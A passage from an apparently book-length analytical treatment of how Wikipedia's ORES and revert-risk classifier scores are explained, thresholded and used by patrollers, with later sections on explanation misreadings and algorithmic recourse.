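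Feature injection was especially useful for checking the whole model. Shortly after the launch, editors complained that ORES was biased against unregistered people. The developers rescored a test set as if unregistered editors had made every edit, and then again as if newcomers had. The linear support vector machine then in use flagged nearly every edit both times, while a gradient-boosting model could still separate damaging edits from good ones. ORES's English damage model later used gradient boosting. This kind of explanation helped many people at once because a developer could act on it by replacing the model.

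Feature injection is less practical for a patroller with a few seconds per edit, because she would have to write a web request. It can also describe an editor who could not exist. If a model uses both registration and account age, changing only registration could create an unregistered person with a five-year-old account. The new score would be correct for those inputs but would not apply to any real editor. A patrolling tool could send the request for her and change related inputs together. One tool for students already sends such requests automatically, to test possible improvements to a draft article one at a time.

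### Explaining thresholds to tool builders

Volunteers who build patrolling tools often have no training in machine learning, but their choice of threshold affects everyone who uses the tool. *PreCall* (Kinkeldey, Gülenman and colleagues, 2019) presents a display designed to help them choose. A slider sets the threshold, and a three-axis chart shows recall, precision and the false-positive rate, which is the share of good edits that the tool flags. Changing any of these values updates the others. Below the chart, circles represent good edits and triangles damaging ones, and their colour shows whether the classifier flagged them.

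In a worked example, a developer wants a short list of edits for people to review. At a threshold of 0.5, recall is 0.569 and precision is 0.347. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises recall to 0.751 but flags 12% of all edits. The developer settles on 0.4, which flags 8%. Kinkeldey and colleagues describe this as minimising the number of flagged edits, but 0.5 would flag fewer, at about 6%, so the choice is a compromise between workload and missed damage.

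The display makes that compromise hard to judge because it rounds to whole percentages of all edits. Missed damage appears as 1% at both 0.3 and 0.4, so the higher threshold seems to miss no more damage. But only about 3.4% of edits are damaging, so a rounded 1% could mean anywhere from about 15% to 44% of all the damage. The difference would be visible if the display showed how many of every 100 damaging edits the tool would miss. The paper describes user studies only as a future step, so it has no evidence on whether the display helps people choose better.

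Before building ORES Explorer, Ye and colleagues interviewed six people who had worked with ORES and learned that some tool builders chose a threshold of 0.5 because it looked like the default. The resulting website explains the basic terms, lets people move a threshold, recommends one for a given purpose and compares how the model treats newcomers and experienced editors. Ten people tested it, five from Wikipedia and five from outside.

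Participants understood that a higher threshold protects good edits but lets more damage through. The seven who designed review tools chose thresholds averaging 0.48. The three who designed bots to revert edits automatically, a task that calls for a higher threshold, chose thresholds averaging 0.61. Ye and colleagues count these choices as consistent with the participants' goals.

However, 0.61 is probably much too low a threshold for a bot. By the figures the Foundation used in 2016, only 43% of edits scoring even above 0.75 were damaging, so a bot with a threshold of 0.61 would probably undo more good edits than damaging ones. The sample may have hidden this, because Ye and colleagues used equal numbers of damaging and good edits in at least the comparison of editor groups, to make damaging edits easier to see. Based on the English model's test rates, about 94% of the edits scoring above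 0.5 in such a sample would be damaging, compared with about 34% among ordinary edits.

Seven participants also made high overall accuracy their first priority, although a classifier that flags nothing is more than 96% accurate on English Wikipedia. Some who were new to machine learning confused false positives with false negatives. Even so, eight of the ten said they trusted the model more after using the site. The study had no comparison group, so it's unclear whether the participants understood more than they would have from the ordinary documentation.

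The comparison of editor groups made it easy for eight participants to see that the model was harsher on newcomers, but seven considered this natural and were not particularly concerned. One suggested that the model had probably seen more edits by experienced people.

### Proposals to give reasons for single scores

PreCall and ORES Explorer show how the model performs over many edits. A patroller who wants to know why one edit received a high score would need something like LIME or Shapley values, and developers experimented with these. According to a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, an early experiment showed how LIME could provide insight into ORES predictions. The task describes the results as promising and proposes a tool to explore them. A developer later closed it along with other old ORES tasks because the Foundation was moving its models to a new platform, Lift Wing. The move seems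 to have ended the work before anyone could establish whether the explanations helped editors.

Another proposal, in a separate Wikimedia Phabricator task, was to attach LIME to KServe, software that the Foundation uses to run its models. A tool could then request an explanation much as it requests a score. According to the task, many of the Foundation's models are based on decision trees, which makes it fairly easy to compute how much each feature matters. TreeSHAP might suit such models better than LIME because it doesn't depend on a random sample.

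*Design and implementation of an explanation interface for the ORES articlequality model*, by Daniel at the Free University of Berlin, describes a planned website with LIME explanations of article grades. Daniel intended to learn what editors needed, show them prototypes and evaluate the finished site. Grading an article usually takes longer than checking an edit, so an editor might have time to read several reasons. The description covers only the plan and reports no results.

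The proposal with the clearest outcome concerned Jade, a tool in which editors would record their own judgements of edits and articles. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Jade UI should provide the target's ORES score, and a human-readable explanation* (2018) asks for Jade to show the ORES prediction, its uncertainty and the features that mattered most, and to let editors agree or disagree with each feature. The proposal cites research suggesting that people give better labels and trust a system more when the system provides explanations.

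One participant in the discussion feared that editors would copy the score into Jade and consider the job done. Editors were already using ORES's quality predictions to update the official grades of articles, and ORES learns to predict quality from such grades. The participant argued that if Jade was meant to collect independent human judgements, it should influence people's thinking as little as possible. The request was eventually declined.

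If editors copied a classifier's answers, their labels would be less useful for testing and retraining it. Suppose the classifier is wrong about 20 of 100 edits. Editors copy its answer for half of the edits, including 10 of the wrong ones, and judge the rest correctly. Their labels then contain 10 errors, all of which agree with the classifier. A developer who tested the classifier against these labels would think it was 90% accurate when it was really 80% accurate. A new version trained on them would learn some of the same mistakes.

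This is a good reason to hide the score from people who provide labels, but it doesn't apply in the same way to patrollers. A patroller in Recent Changes has usually seen the flag already, because she used it to find the edit. Jade could also have shown the explanation only after an editor recorded her judgement. She could then have commented on the model's reasons without letting them influence her initial judgement, though she might have been tempted to revise it.

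### Revert-risk models

The Foundation has since introduced revert-risk models, which predict whether other editors will undo an edit. The language-agnostic version covers every language edition of Wikipedia and doesn't need volunteers to label edits first. But it doesn't separate vandalism from honest mistakes, because editors revert both. A patroller who sees a high revert risk therefore knows less about how to treat the editor than one who sees ORES's two scores.

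In August 2023, the team responsible for Wikipedia's editing software asked in Wikimedia Phabricator's *[SPIKE] How might the Editing Team leverage the "revert risk" model* what information the model could provide about why an edit was likely to be reverted. A researcher had previously shown the team examples with SHAP values, and team members wanted to tell people how likely their edit was to be reverted and which features made it so. Later comments explain what information is needed to score an edit, but they don't answer the question about reasons. Developers later made it possible to score an edit before its author saves it, and the last comments concern thresholds, which had been set for 20 wikis.

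Those thresholds raise the same problem as the ORES labels, but to a greater degree. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Set the thresholds Revert Risk models to be used* states a preference for a single threshold for all wikis. A later task, Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request*, instead calculates a separate threshold for each of a further group of wikis, aiming to flag about 15% of the edits that nobody reverted. Its counts are based on edits made since August 2024. They show how much the meaning of a flag would vary:

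| Wikipedia | Threshold | Reverted edits that were flagged | Flagged edits that were reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.87 | 76% | 39% |
| German | 0.56 | 80% | 18% |
| Malay | 0.94 | 30% | 14% |
| Japanese | 0.78 | 56% | 9% |
| Esperanto | 0.35 | 68% | 3% |
| Urdu | 0.26 | 80% | 1% |

The figures in the last column differ mainly because reverts are much more common on some wikis than on others. Editors reverted about 11% of the Bulgarian edits but only 0.2% of the Urdu ones. An Urdu patroller would have to read about 104 flagged edits to find one that somebody had reverted. The true precision could be higher, since a small community may have overlooked damage in some of the other 103. Even so, "likely to be reverted" would poorly describe an edit with a 1% chance of being reverted.

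### What the style guide asks for

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Writing for machine-assisted experiences* advises designers to explain only what people need to decide or act, and to put technical detail behind a link. Under this guidance, flags don't need a label, though designers may name the kind of model and link to its documentation. It recommends a disclaimer for editors only when a flag leads to a compulsory change or an automatic action. For automated interventions against abuse, it recommends more, including clear instructions, a way to give feedback and, where available, some indication of the system's reasoning.

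The advice suits patrolling, where every extra sentence takes time to read. The experiments with fraud analysts also give little reason to think that listing influential features would improve a patroller's decisions. But the guide also tells designers not to hide uncertainty when it affects trust or a decision, and to show a confidence score where appropriate. A raw score can misrepresent that uncertainty, because an ORES score of 0.75 did not mean a 75% chance that an edit was damaging.

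A short statement of how often flags are right on the patroller's own wiki would meet both requirements. A Bulgarian patroller would learn that editors reverted about two in five flagged edits, and an Urdu patroller that they reverted about one in 100. Each could then decide how much time to spend on flagged edits. The developers already calculate these figures when they set the thresholds.

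## What Wikipedia editors did with the scores

The coloured flags in Recent Changes came without reasons, but they greatly changed which edits people reverted. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) measured the change on 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. Halfaker led the development of ORES and co-wrote most of the research discussed below, so much of this evidence comes from someone with a stake in the system.

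The researchers used regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below an arbitrary threshold. If the threshold is 0.75, an edit that scores 0.751 is flagged and one that scores 0.749 isn't, although the two are almost equally likely to be damaging. Without flags, the share of reverted edits should change smoothly with the score, so a sudden jump at the threshold is probably an effect of the flag. Comparing all flagged edits with all unflagged ones would reveal little about this effect, because flagged edits are worse on average and editors would revert more of them anyway.

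They kept only edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold and left out edits by bots. An edit counted as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours. The model for the probability that somebody reverts edit *r* is

$$\log\frac{P(Y_r)}{1-P(Y_r)}=\alpha_1(s_r-c_{jw})+\tau_j\,\mathbf{1}[s_r>c_{jw}]+\alpha_2(s_r-c_{jw})\,\mathbf{1}[s_r>c_{jw}]+\alpha_w$$

where *s* is the edit's score and *c* is the threshold for flag *j* on wiki *w*. The term **1**[…] equals 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The slope below the threshold is α₁, the change in slope above it is α₂, and α with the subscript *w* allows some wikis to revert more than others. The effect of the flag is τ, the jump in log-odds at the threshold.

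| Flag | Reverted just below | Reverted just above | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" (yellow) | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% | 3.4 |
| "Likely damaging" (orange) | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% | 2.7 |
| "Very likely damaging" (red) | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% | 1.5 |

The percentages are the model's estimates for English Wikipedia, while the jumps in odds apply to all 23 editions. The result for the red flag is the least reliable, because on some wikis bots revert edits above the same threshold. An edit just below the red threshold already has an orange flag, so the red one adds less.

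The yellow flag had the largest effect on the odds, even though the software doesn't show it by default. Some patrollers turn it on. Others may use the matching filter, which removes every edit below the threshold from their list. The study can't separate the effect of the colour from that of the filter.

The jumps also don't show how many reverts the flags added overall. Patrollers have limited time, so flags may draw them away from edits just below the threshold, and the jump would then exaggerate the increase. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare reverts before and after ORES arrived, but the numbers varied too much over time. They also question whether thresholds are fair, since two nearly identical edits can receive very different treatment. As an alternative, they point to Huggle, a patrolling tool that sorts edits by how likely they are to be vandalism.

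### Whose edits the flags affected

Recent Changes also shows who made each edit. An unregistered editor appears as an IP address, and a registered editor's name is red if she hasn't created a user page, a profile which committed editors usually create early on. Patrollers may use these signs to decide whose edits to check, and so look too hard at newcomers and too little at everyone else.

| Flag | Group | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
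|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Yellow | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Yellow | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Yellow | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Orange | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Orange | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

At the orange threshold, the gap in revert rates between unregistered and registered editors shrank from 18 percentage points to under 6 because editors reverted many more edits by registered people. TeBlunthuis and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as a reduction in bias, although unregistered people also had more of their edits reverted than before. At the red threshold, the flag had a slightly larger effect on unregistered editors.

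Among registered editors, the yellow flag instead widened the gap between newer and more established editors. It raised reverts by about 12 points for those without a user page and by only about 3 for those with one. The study found no clear difference at the other two thresholds, where it had little data on established editors; only 687 edits by people with user pages scored close to the red threshold.

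The percentages for the yellow flag are approximate. The overall jump of about 11.6 points is larger than the jumps for both unregistered editors (5.7) and registered editors (9.7), which can't happen if the mix of editors is the same on both sides of the threshold. The mismatch probably arises because each comparison comes from a separately fitted model.

### Reverts that other editors undid

A revert may itself be a mistake. TeBlunthuis and colleagues called a revert controversial if a third editor later undid it. For unregistered editors, the share of reverts that were controversial fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the orange threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the red one, but the evidence was unclear at the yellow threshold. They found no effect at any threshold for editors without user pages.

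These shares cover only reverted edits, and the flags increased the number of reverts. Out of 1,000 edits by unregistered people just below the orange threshold, editors would revert 335, and others would undo about 10 of those reverts. Just above the threshold, they would revert 502, and others would undo about 14. So each revert was slightly less likely to be controversial, but an unregistered person's edit was more likely to be reverted controversially.

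Many wrongful reverts never appear in these counts, because nobody notices them or the newcomer gives up. The flag could also make a bad revert look justified and so discourage a third editor from undoing it.

### Attention or judgement

A flag can lead a patroller to read an edit she would otherwise have missed, which is what the designers wanted. It can also lead her to judge an edit she is already reading as damaging, which may amount to overreliance.

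The probability of a revert is the probability that somebody reads the edit multiplied by the probability that the reader reverts it. Very different values of these two probabilities can produce the same jump. The figures below are invented to match the jump at the yellow threshold.

| What the flag changes | Edits somebody reads | Share of those that readers revert | Edits reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
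| Only attention | 14% → 43% | 40% → 40% | 5.6% → 17.2% |
| Only judgement | 50% → 50% | 11.2% → 34.4% | 5.6% → 17.2% |

The study's data include reverts but not which edits patrollers read, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. The smaller effect on unregistered editors could be explained either way. Patrollers may already have been reading most of those editors' changes, so the flag would have drawn their attention to fewer new ones. Or they may already have been suspicious of unregistered editors, so the flag would have added little to their suspicion.

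Some evidence suggests that the flags drew patrollers' attention to edits rather than persuading them to revert. The share of reverts that other editors undid was steady or slightly lower, and we would expect it to be higher if the flags had persuaded patrollers to revert many good edits. Patrollers also describe using the flags to direct their attention. For *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020), Smith, Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 people who built, used or studied ORES. One editor said that the colours helped him see the edits he needed to see, and another called the predictions a "heads-up". However, people may not notice when a label influences them.

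The measured precision of the flags, however, suggests that editors reverted some good edits. By the Foundation's 2016 figures for English Wikipedia, 43% of all edits above the orange threshold were damaging. The rate rises with the score, so edits just above the threshold should be damaging less often than that, but editors reverted 46% to 49% of them. Similarly, about 15% of all edits above the yellow threshold were damaging, and editors reverted about 17% of the edits just above it. This evidence is weak because the models and thresholds changed after 2016 and editors also revert edits for reasons other than damage, such as disputes over content.

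The experiment also can't show whether a fuller explanation would have helped. Every edit with a given flag had the same short label, so there were no flagged edits with reasons to compare with those without. To test this, a wiki could add reasons to a random half of its flagged edits, record which edits patrollers open, and ask editors who can't see the flags to judge the edits afterwards. The records would measure attention, and the later judgements would show whether the reasons led patrollers to make better decisions.

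### How well ORES judged different editors

The flags affected registered editors' edits most at the yellow and orange thresholds, so ORES's accuracy on those edits matters. Tran, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?*, provide some evidence from a study of edits made through Tor, a network that hides its users' IP addresses. Wikipedia blocks such edits, but the block was imperfect, and the researchers found 11,363 of them on English Wikipedia between 2007 and 2018. They compared these with edits from the same months by other unregistered people, by registered people making their first edit, and by registered people with earlier edits.

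Four coders judged samples of article edits from all four groups without seeing who had made them. In a trial on 160 edits, pairs of coders agreed 80% of the time. The AUC in the last column measures how well ORES ranked each group's damaging edits above its good ones.

| Editors | Damaging, by hand coding | Reverted, 2007–2013 | AUC of ORES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor | 29.9% | 41.1% | 0.753 |
| Other unregistered | 27.9% | 30.3% | 0.814 |
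| Registered, first edit | 35.4% | 35.2% | 0.708 |
| Registered, with earlier edits | 7.3% | 5.5% | 0.673 |

ORES was best at telling good edits from damaging ones among ordinary unregistered editors and worst among registered editors who had edited before. The flags may therefore have had the most influence where the scores were least informative. But the two studies cover different years and define their groups differently. The lowest AUC is also uncertain, because the coders found few damaging edits by registered editors who had edited before.

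Tran and colleagues conclude that Tor edits were similar in quality to those of other unregistered people and of first-time editors, although in their regression the first-time edits were slightly worse. Editors still reverted Tor edits much more often. One reason is that Tor users reverted other people more, and about seven in ten of those reverts were undone. Of the Tor edits that were not themselves reverts, 64% survived, almost the same as the 65% for first-time editors. Suspicion may also have contributed, since editors mentioned something connected with using Tor, such as a proxy or a ban, in 7.6% of the reverts for which they gave a reason.

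The researchers also used ORES's feature injection to score every edit as if a brand-new account had made it. This changed the AUC by at most 0.01 in any group. That doesn't show that ORES treats the groups equally, because the AUC compares edits only within a group. If a model added 0.2 to the score of every unregistered editor's edit, the order of those edits and their AUC would stay the same.

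The general accuracy figures for ORES were badly wrong for Tor edits. The table uses the threshold set to catch at least 75% of damaging edits.

| | Expected from ORES's tests | Tor edits |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged edits that are damaging | 23% | 40% |
| Damaging edits that are flagged | 75% | 81% |
| Edits left to read | 11% | 61% |

Flags on Tor edits were right more often than a patroller who knew only the general figure would have expected, because damage was far more common among these edits than among edits in general. A display of overall performance would be more useful if it gave separate figures for groups of editors whose rates of damage differ widely. But such figures would encourage patrollers to judge an edit by who made it, which Wikipedia's critics of "profiling" object to.

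When the researchers examined a small sample of edits on which ORES and the coders disagreed, they often found good reasons for the disagreement. For example, the coders had noticed links to spam or personal websites and considered whether new text suited the rest of the page. A list of the features behind the score would not have revealed these problems, because ORES doesn't check for them.

### Finding faults by collecting mistakes

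Editors discovered some of ORES's faults without seeing explanations of individual scores. Halfaker and Geiger describe how a volunteer called Rotpunkt set up a page on Italian Wikipedia where patrollers could report the damage model's mistakes. Within hours, he and others had noticed patterns in the false positives and begun sorting them under headings, including one for corrections to the verb "to have".

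The developers had given all their damage models a feature that counts informal words. Its list included "ha" as laughter because English vandalism turns up on many other wikis. But "ha" means "has" in Italian, so the Italian model was treating an ordinary verb as a sign of damage. The developers removed "ha" from the Italian list but kept "hahaha", and the new model was clearly better.

A feature attribution might have helped here too. An Italian speaker who saw "informal word +0.33" beside a corrected verb would probably have been suspicious, but she might have dismissed it as a single odd result. The developers instead saw a page of similar mistakes, which showed that the fault was systematic and worth fixing.

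On Basque Wikipedia, the fault was in a model that grades articles. After using it for a year, a volunteer noticed that it seemed to give too much weight to category links, which place an article in lists of related articles. The developers removed category links from the model's inputs and retrained it. Its test results became slightly worse, but editors reported that its grades better matched their own idea of quality. The developers chose to follow the editors' opinion over the test results. Nobody seems to have checked that opinion in a blind comparison.

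In a third case, explanations of scores would have misled people. A volunteer on Spanish Wikipedia built PatruBOT, which automatically reverted any edit that scored above a threshold. Confused editors asked the ORES team why ORES disliked their edits. A list of features might have answered them, but the main fault was that the bot's threshold was far too low. According to Smith and colleagues, about 75% of its reverts were wrong. Editors examined its mistakes together on wiki pages and agreed that it should stop, and an administrator blocked its account. A later bot does the same job with a higher threshold.

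*ORES-Inspect* (Levonian, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes a website for making such audits more systematic. The site uses 35.6 million edits that people made to English Wikipedia in 2019, with the score ORES gave each edit at the time. An editor can filter the edits, for example to show only those by newcomers or those to certain articles. She then judges individual edits on which ORES and the community disagreed, and the site counts how often ORES was wrong. She can compare two groups of editors by changing the filters.

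| | Somebody reverted it | Nobody reverted it within a year |
|---|---|---|
| ORES predicted damage | Not shown | "Unexpected Consensus": possible false alarm |
| ORES predicted no damage | "Unexpected Reverts": possible missed damage | Not shown |

This takes much less time than searching random edits, most of which are fine. But the flagging experiment shows a problem with using reverts to find errors. If a flag persuades someone to revert a good edit, the edit goes in the top left cell, where ORES seems to have been right. Damage that both ORES and the patrollers missed goes in the bottom right cell. An auditor who wants to find these errors also has to judge a random sample from the two hidden cells. Levonian and colleagues planned to interview editors and share the results of audits, so their account doesn't show whether the site helps editors find faults they would otherwise miss.

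### What people wanted from ORES

Smith and colleagues interviewed 16 people and identified five shared values. Interviewees wanted ORES to reduce maintenance work, leave final decisions to humans, support different ways of working, encourage good relations with diverse editors and be trustworthy. Only seven of the 16 took part mainly as editors. Halfaker was both an interviewee and a co-author, although he did not analyse the interviews or write up the results.

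Editors were willing to accept more false alarms to catch more damage, as long as a person made the final decision. This is reasonable if patrollers read flagged edits carefully, but riskier if the flags sway their judgement, which the experiment does not rule out.

A patroller's software can also limit how she acts on her judgement. Halfaker pointed out that Huggle had no button for editing a page. A patroller could easily revert an almost good edit, but to correct it she had to open the page in a browser, so even a perfect explanation of a small mistake might lead to a revert.

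One editor said that he didn't need to know how a BMW works to know how to drive it. He wanted trusted editors to be able to tell the developers whether a flag was right. He also suggested replacing the sliding scale for scores with buttons that show only the good edits, only the bad ones or only those in the middle. A newcomer wanted the algorithm to show people what was wrong with their edit and how they could have done it properly.

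Halfaker also said he based ORES's scores on information about the edit itself and left out others' past reactions to the editor, such as warnings, because he didn't want ORES to use "rap sheets". He estimated that including this history might have halved the number of edits patrollers had to review. An explanation of a single score wouldn't reveal this trade-off, although it affects every patroller's workload.

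### Testing the newer filters

Wikimedia Phabricator lists a separate revert-risk threshold for each wiki, for use in a dashboard that shows moderators recent edits filtered by that risk. The developers tested each threshold on past edits, leaving out edits that were themselves reverts. On German Wikipedia, editors had reverted 18% of the edits that the filter would have selected.

Such tests show how well a model predicts what editors did before they had the filter. Once editors use the filter, it can influence which edits they revert, and developers measure the filter against those reverts. Suppose German editors reverted one in 20 of the selected edits that they would have left alone without the filter. The measured precision would rise from 18% to 22% even though the model was no better, and some of the extra reverts might be wrong. Developers could avoid this by hiding the flag on a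 random sample of edits or by asking volunteers to judge edits without seeing the scores.

Automoderator, a newer tool from the Foundation, reverts edits without a patroller, so its mistakes depend on the model and the threshold, as PatruBOT's did. *Revision quality algorithms*, a talk at Wikimania 2024, compared three of the available models from a user's point of view, with a case study from Romanian Wikipedia. An evaluation of Automoderator could compare edits just above and below the threshold, as TeBlunthuis and colleagues did, and check whether the people who made them edit again.

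## When an explanation is taken as advice on what to change

A newcomer who learns that an informal word added 0.33 to her edit's score, and that a reference subtracted 0.11, will probably conclude that she should avoid slang and cite more sources. That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the shares. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how often people draw conclusions like this and whether a chatbot can correct them.

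### What people read into an explanation

The study began with interviews of nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no formal training in machine learning. They looked at the case of Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit. A neural network with six inputs had given him a score of 31 for his chance of approval. The participants saw three explanations of this score, one at a time: first Shapley values, then a counterfactual, and then a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which plot how Alex's score would change as one feature varies and the others stay fixed.

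For each explanation, participants said which features had mattered most, whether a feature's current value had raised or lowered the score, what would happen if that value increased, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. No explanation could answer all four questions, but participants rarely concluded that an answer was missing.

| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion | Participants, out of 9 |
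|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | A share's sign and size show how the score would respond to a change in the feature | 4 |
| Shapley values | The signs show how to change the features to get a better score | 3 |
| Counterfactual | The features it changes were the most important for the original score | 7 |
| ICE curves | The shape or size of a curve shows how important the feature was | 9 |
| ICE curves | Alex's curves also apply to other applicants | 9 |

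One participant saw that three features had contributed negatively and reasoned that "their values were low and we need to increase them". But readers can't tell from a feature's share which way the score would move if the feature increased, as with the rising and falling classifiers described earlier.

Alex's curves may not apply to anyone else, because features can interact and other applicants differ from him in the features that the curves hold fixed.

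Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these mistakes. Participants tended to choose the explanation they found clearest and use it for every question. When another explanation happened to agree with their conclusion, they took this as confirmation. The first version of the chatbot, which answered each question with a suitable explanation, also left many misreadings uncorrected because it never told people what was wrong with their original reasoning.

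### Correcting the misreading

The improved chatbot checks each question against a stored description of what the explanation on the screen can be used to answer. If that explanation can't be used to answer the question, the chatbot displays the reason and then an explanation that can.

The researchers tested it online with 316 people. Each person saw either Shapley values or ICE curves, with one of three kinds of help. Those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The right answer to six of these questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people chose that answer.

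| Help before the test | Shapley values | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| A short note on what the explanation shows | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that points out what the explanation can't show | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| The same, plus an explanation that answers the question | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With the full chatbot, people chose "cannot tell" more often, but they also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer. For Shapley values, their accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4%.

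The improvement may be smaller in ordinary use. People with the full chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those with only the note, so some of the gain could come from extra practice. The test also asked about much the same misreadings from the interviews that the chatbot's stored descriptions listed. Everyone took the test straight afterwards, and nobody had to act on an answer. Even with the full chatbot, people missed more than a third of the questions that can't be answered from the explanation.

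### Why a change in the score may not help

Even someone who reads an explanation correctly can get bad advice from it. In the invented example, the edit would lose its flag if its author had an account. She could open one in a minute and save the same text again, which would lower the score without improving the edit. If she instead replaced the informal word with a neutral one, both the score and the article might improve. The classifier's output doesn't show which change would improve the article, because the classifier learned which features tend to occur with damage, not which ones cause it.

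Some changes are impossible. If a classifier uses the age of an account, for example, a user can't immediately make the account older. Changing one feature may also change others. A newcomer who registers will have a brand-new account, and a classifier might penalize that just as much as having no account.

### Algorithmic recourse

Research on algorithmic recourse tries to find changes that a person can actually make. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, published in 2019, Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs that she can control. For a person with features *x*, their program looks for the cheapest action *a* that solves

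$$\min_{a\in A(x)}\ \text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=\text{approve}$$

The set *A*(*x*) contains only the changes the applicant can make. For example, it might hold her age fixed, or let her gain a degree but not lose one. For linear classifiers, the program can also prove that no permitted change would get her the loan, so a lender could count how many applicants have no way to obtain one.

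The sum *x* + *a* is correct only if each change leaves the other features alone. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera removed this condition in 2021 in *Algorithmic Recourse: from Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions*. They use a causal model, a set of equations that give each feature as a function of its causes and a remainder specific to the person. An intervention replaces the equation for one feature with a chosen value and keeps the other equations, so features that depend on the changed one change too.

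Suppose a lender computes the probability of repayment as income/200 + savings/50, with both in thousands of euros, and approves applicants who score at least 0.54. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 12 scores 0.20 + 0.24 = 0.44. If neither feature affects the other, she would be approved with an income of 60 or savings of 17.

Now suppose people's savings depend on their income:

$$\text{savings}=0.25\times\text{income}+U$$

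Her remainder *U* is 12 − 10 = 2. If she finds a job that pays 50, the equation puts her savings at 12.5 + 2 = 14.5, and her score becomes 0.25 + 0.29 = 0.54. She therefore needs a raise of 10, half the raise found by the simpler calculation. Side effects can also increase the income she needs. If the job requires her to move, and the lender deducts 0.05 for a recent change of address, she would score only 0.49 and need an income of 55.

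The savings target has a different problem, because she could meet it by borrowing 5 from a relative and putting it in her account. She would reach 0.54 without earning any more, which would satisfy the lender's formula, but the new debt might make her less likely to repay the lender. A program that models only how the features affect one another would miss this, because it doesn't model what causes repayment. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse* (2023), Gunnar König, Timo Freiesleben and Moritz Grosse-Wentrup therefore look for actions that improve the outcome itself, which requires still more causal knowledge.

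### Objections to recourse

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan question whether such advice is as neutral as it looks. They also discuss the main reasons that American lenders must give when they refuse credit.

A change in a feature may not correspond to any clear action. "Increase your income by €10,000" could mean working longer hours, changing jobs or moving to another city. The method of Ustun and colleagues can exclude impossible changes, and the intervals that Röber and colleagues tested give people more than one target. With either approach, the applicant still has to work out how to earn the money.

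Another objection is that a program can misjudge how hard a change is for a particular person. It has to compare the difficulty of getting a raise with that of saving more, and it often does so using the spread of each feature in the data. The distance measure that Wachter and colleagues recommend works this way. But incomes can vary widely between people without being easy for any one person to change. A developer could ask applicants what they find difficult. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because the lender offers an explanation so that people can make their own choices, but must learn a great deal about their lives to make it useful.

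Following the advice may also affect other parts of an applicant's life. If she takes a second job to raise her income, she may have less time for her children, an effect the lender's program doesn't include. The lender may also retrain its model before she reaches the target. It could address this by promising to honour its advice for a year, but it would then bear the risk that the advice was wrong.

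Causal models can account for side effects, but only if somebody knows the right equations. In a 2020 paper on recourse under imperfect causal knowledge, Karimi, Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations. They suggest actions that are likely to work given the uncertainty. In the example, if the applicant would save only 10% of a raise, an income of 50 would leave her with savings of 13 and a score of 0.51.

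Barocas and colleagues also object that the lender chooses which of many possible changes to show. The lender could recommend the change that brings it the most business. Causal modelling doesn't remove this conflict of interest. A regulator, however, could require the lender to show several options or let applicants try out changes themselves.

### One more citation

Halfaker and Geiger describe a tool that gave this kind of advice. Sage Ross built it for Wiki Education, an organisation that supports students who edit Wikipedia as coursework. The tool used ORES to grade a student's draft, then used feature injection to grade it again as if it had one more citation, one more image or one more heading. It suggested whichever addition raised the predicted quality most.

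Suppose a draft has a 30% predicted chance of reaching a certain grade, and that this rises to 34% with another citation, 33% with another image and 38% with another heading. The tool would suggest adding a heading. But in existing articles, headings partly reflect how much work people have put in, since long, well-organised articles need more of them. The model can learn that headings go with quality even if a heading adds little by itself. A student who adds one then raises her draft's predicted chance without doing the work that headings usually reflect.

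| Suggestion | Improves the article if | Improves only the score if |
|---|---|---|
| Another citation | It supports a claim that had no source | It doesn't support the sentence before it |
| Another image | It shows something the text describes | It is there for decoration |
| Another heading | A long section covers two subjects | It divides two short paragraphs |

The tool can't distinguish these cases because it changes a count, while the student decides what to add. The suggestion is more useful as a question about the draft, such as whether any claim still lacks a source. Students also have teachers who can reject a pointless heading, whereas someone editing alone would have only the score to go by.

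Later experiments with Reference Check, a different prompt that asks people to cite a source when they add new text without one, provide some evidence on citations. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* reports that people who saw the prompt were 2.2 times more likely to publish new text that had a reference and stayed up for 48 hours. The revert rate is more informative, because this measure partly counts whether people did what the prompt asked. In interim results from a later test, the Wikimedia Foundation found that editors reverted 25.3% of edits that received the prompt, compared with 29.3% of similar edits that didn't. The added citations may have made the text better, or patrollers may have been more lenient when they saw a footnote. Someone would have to check the sources to find out which.

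### Tone Check

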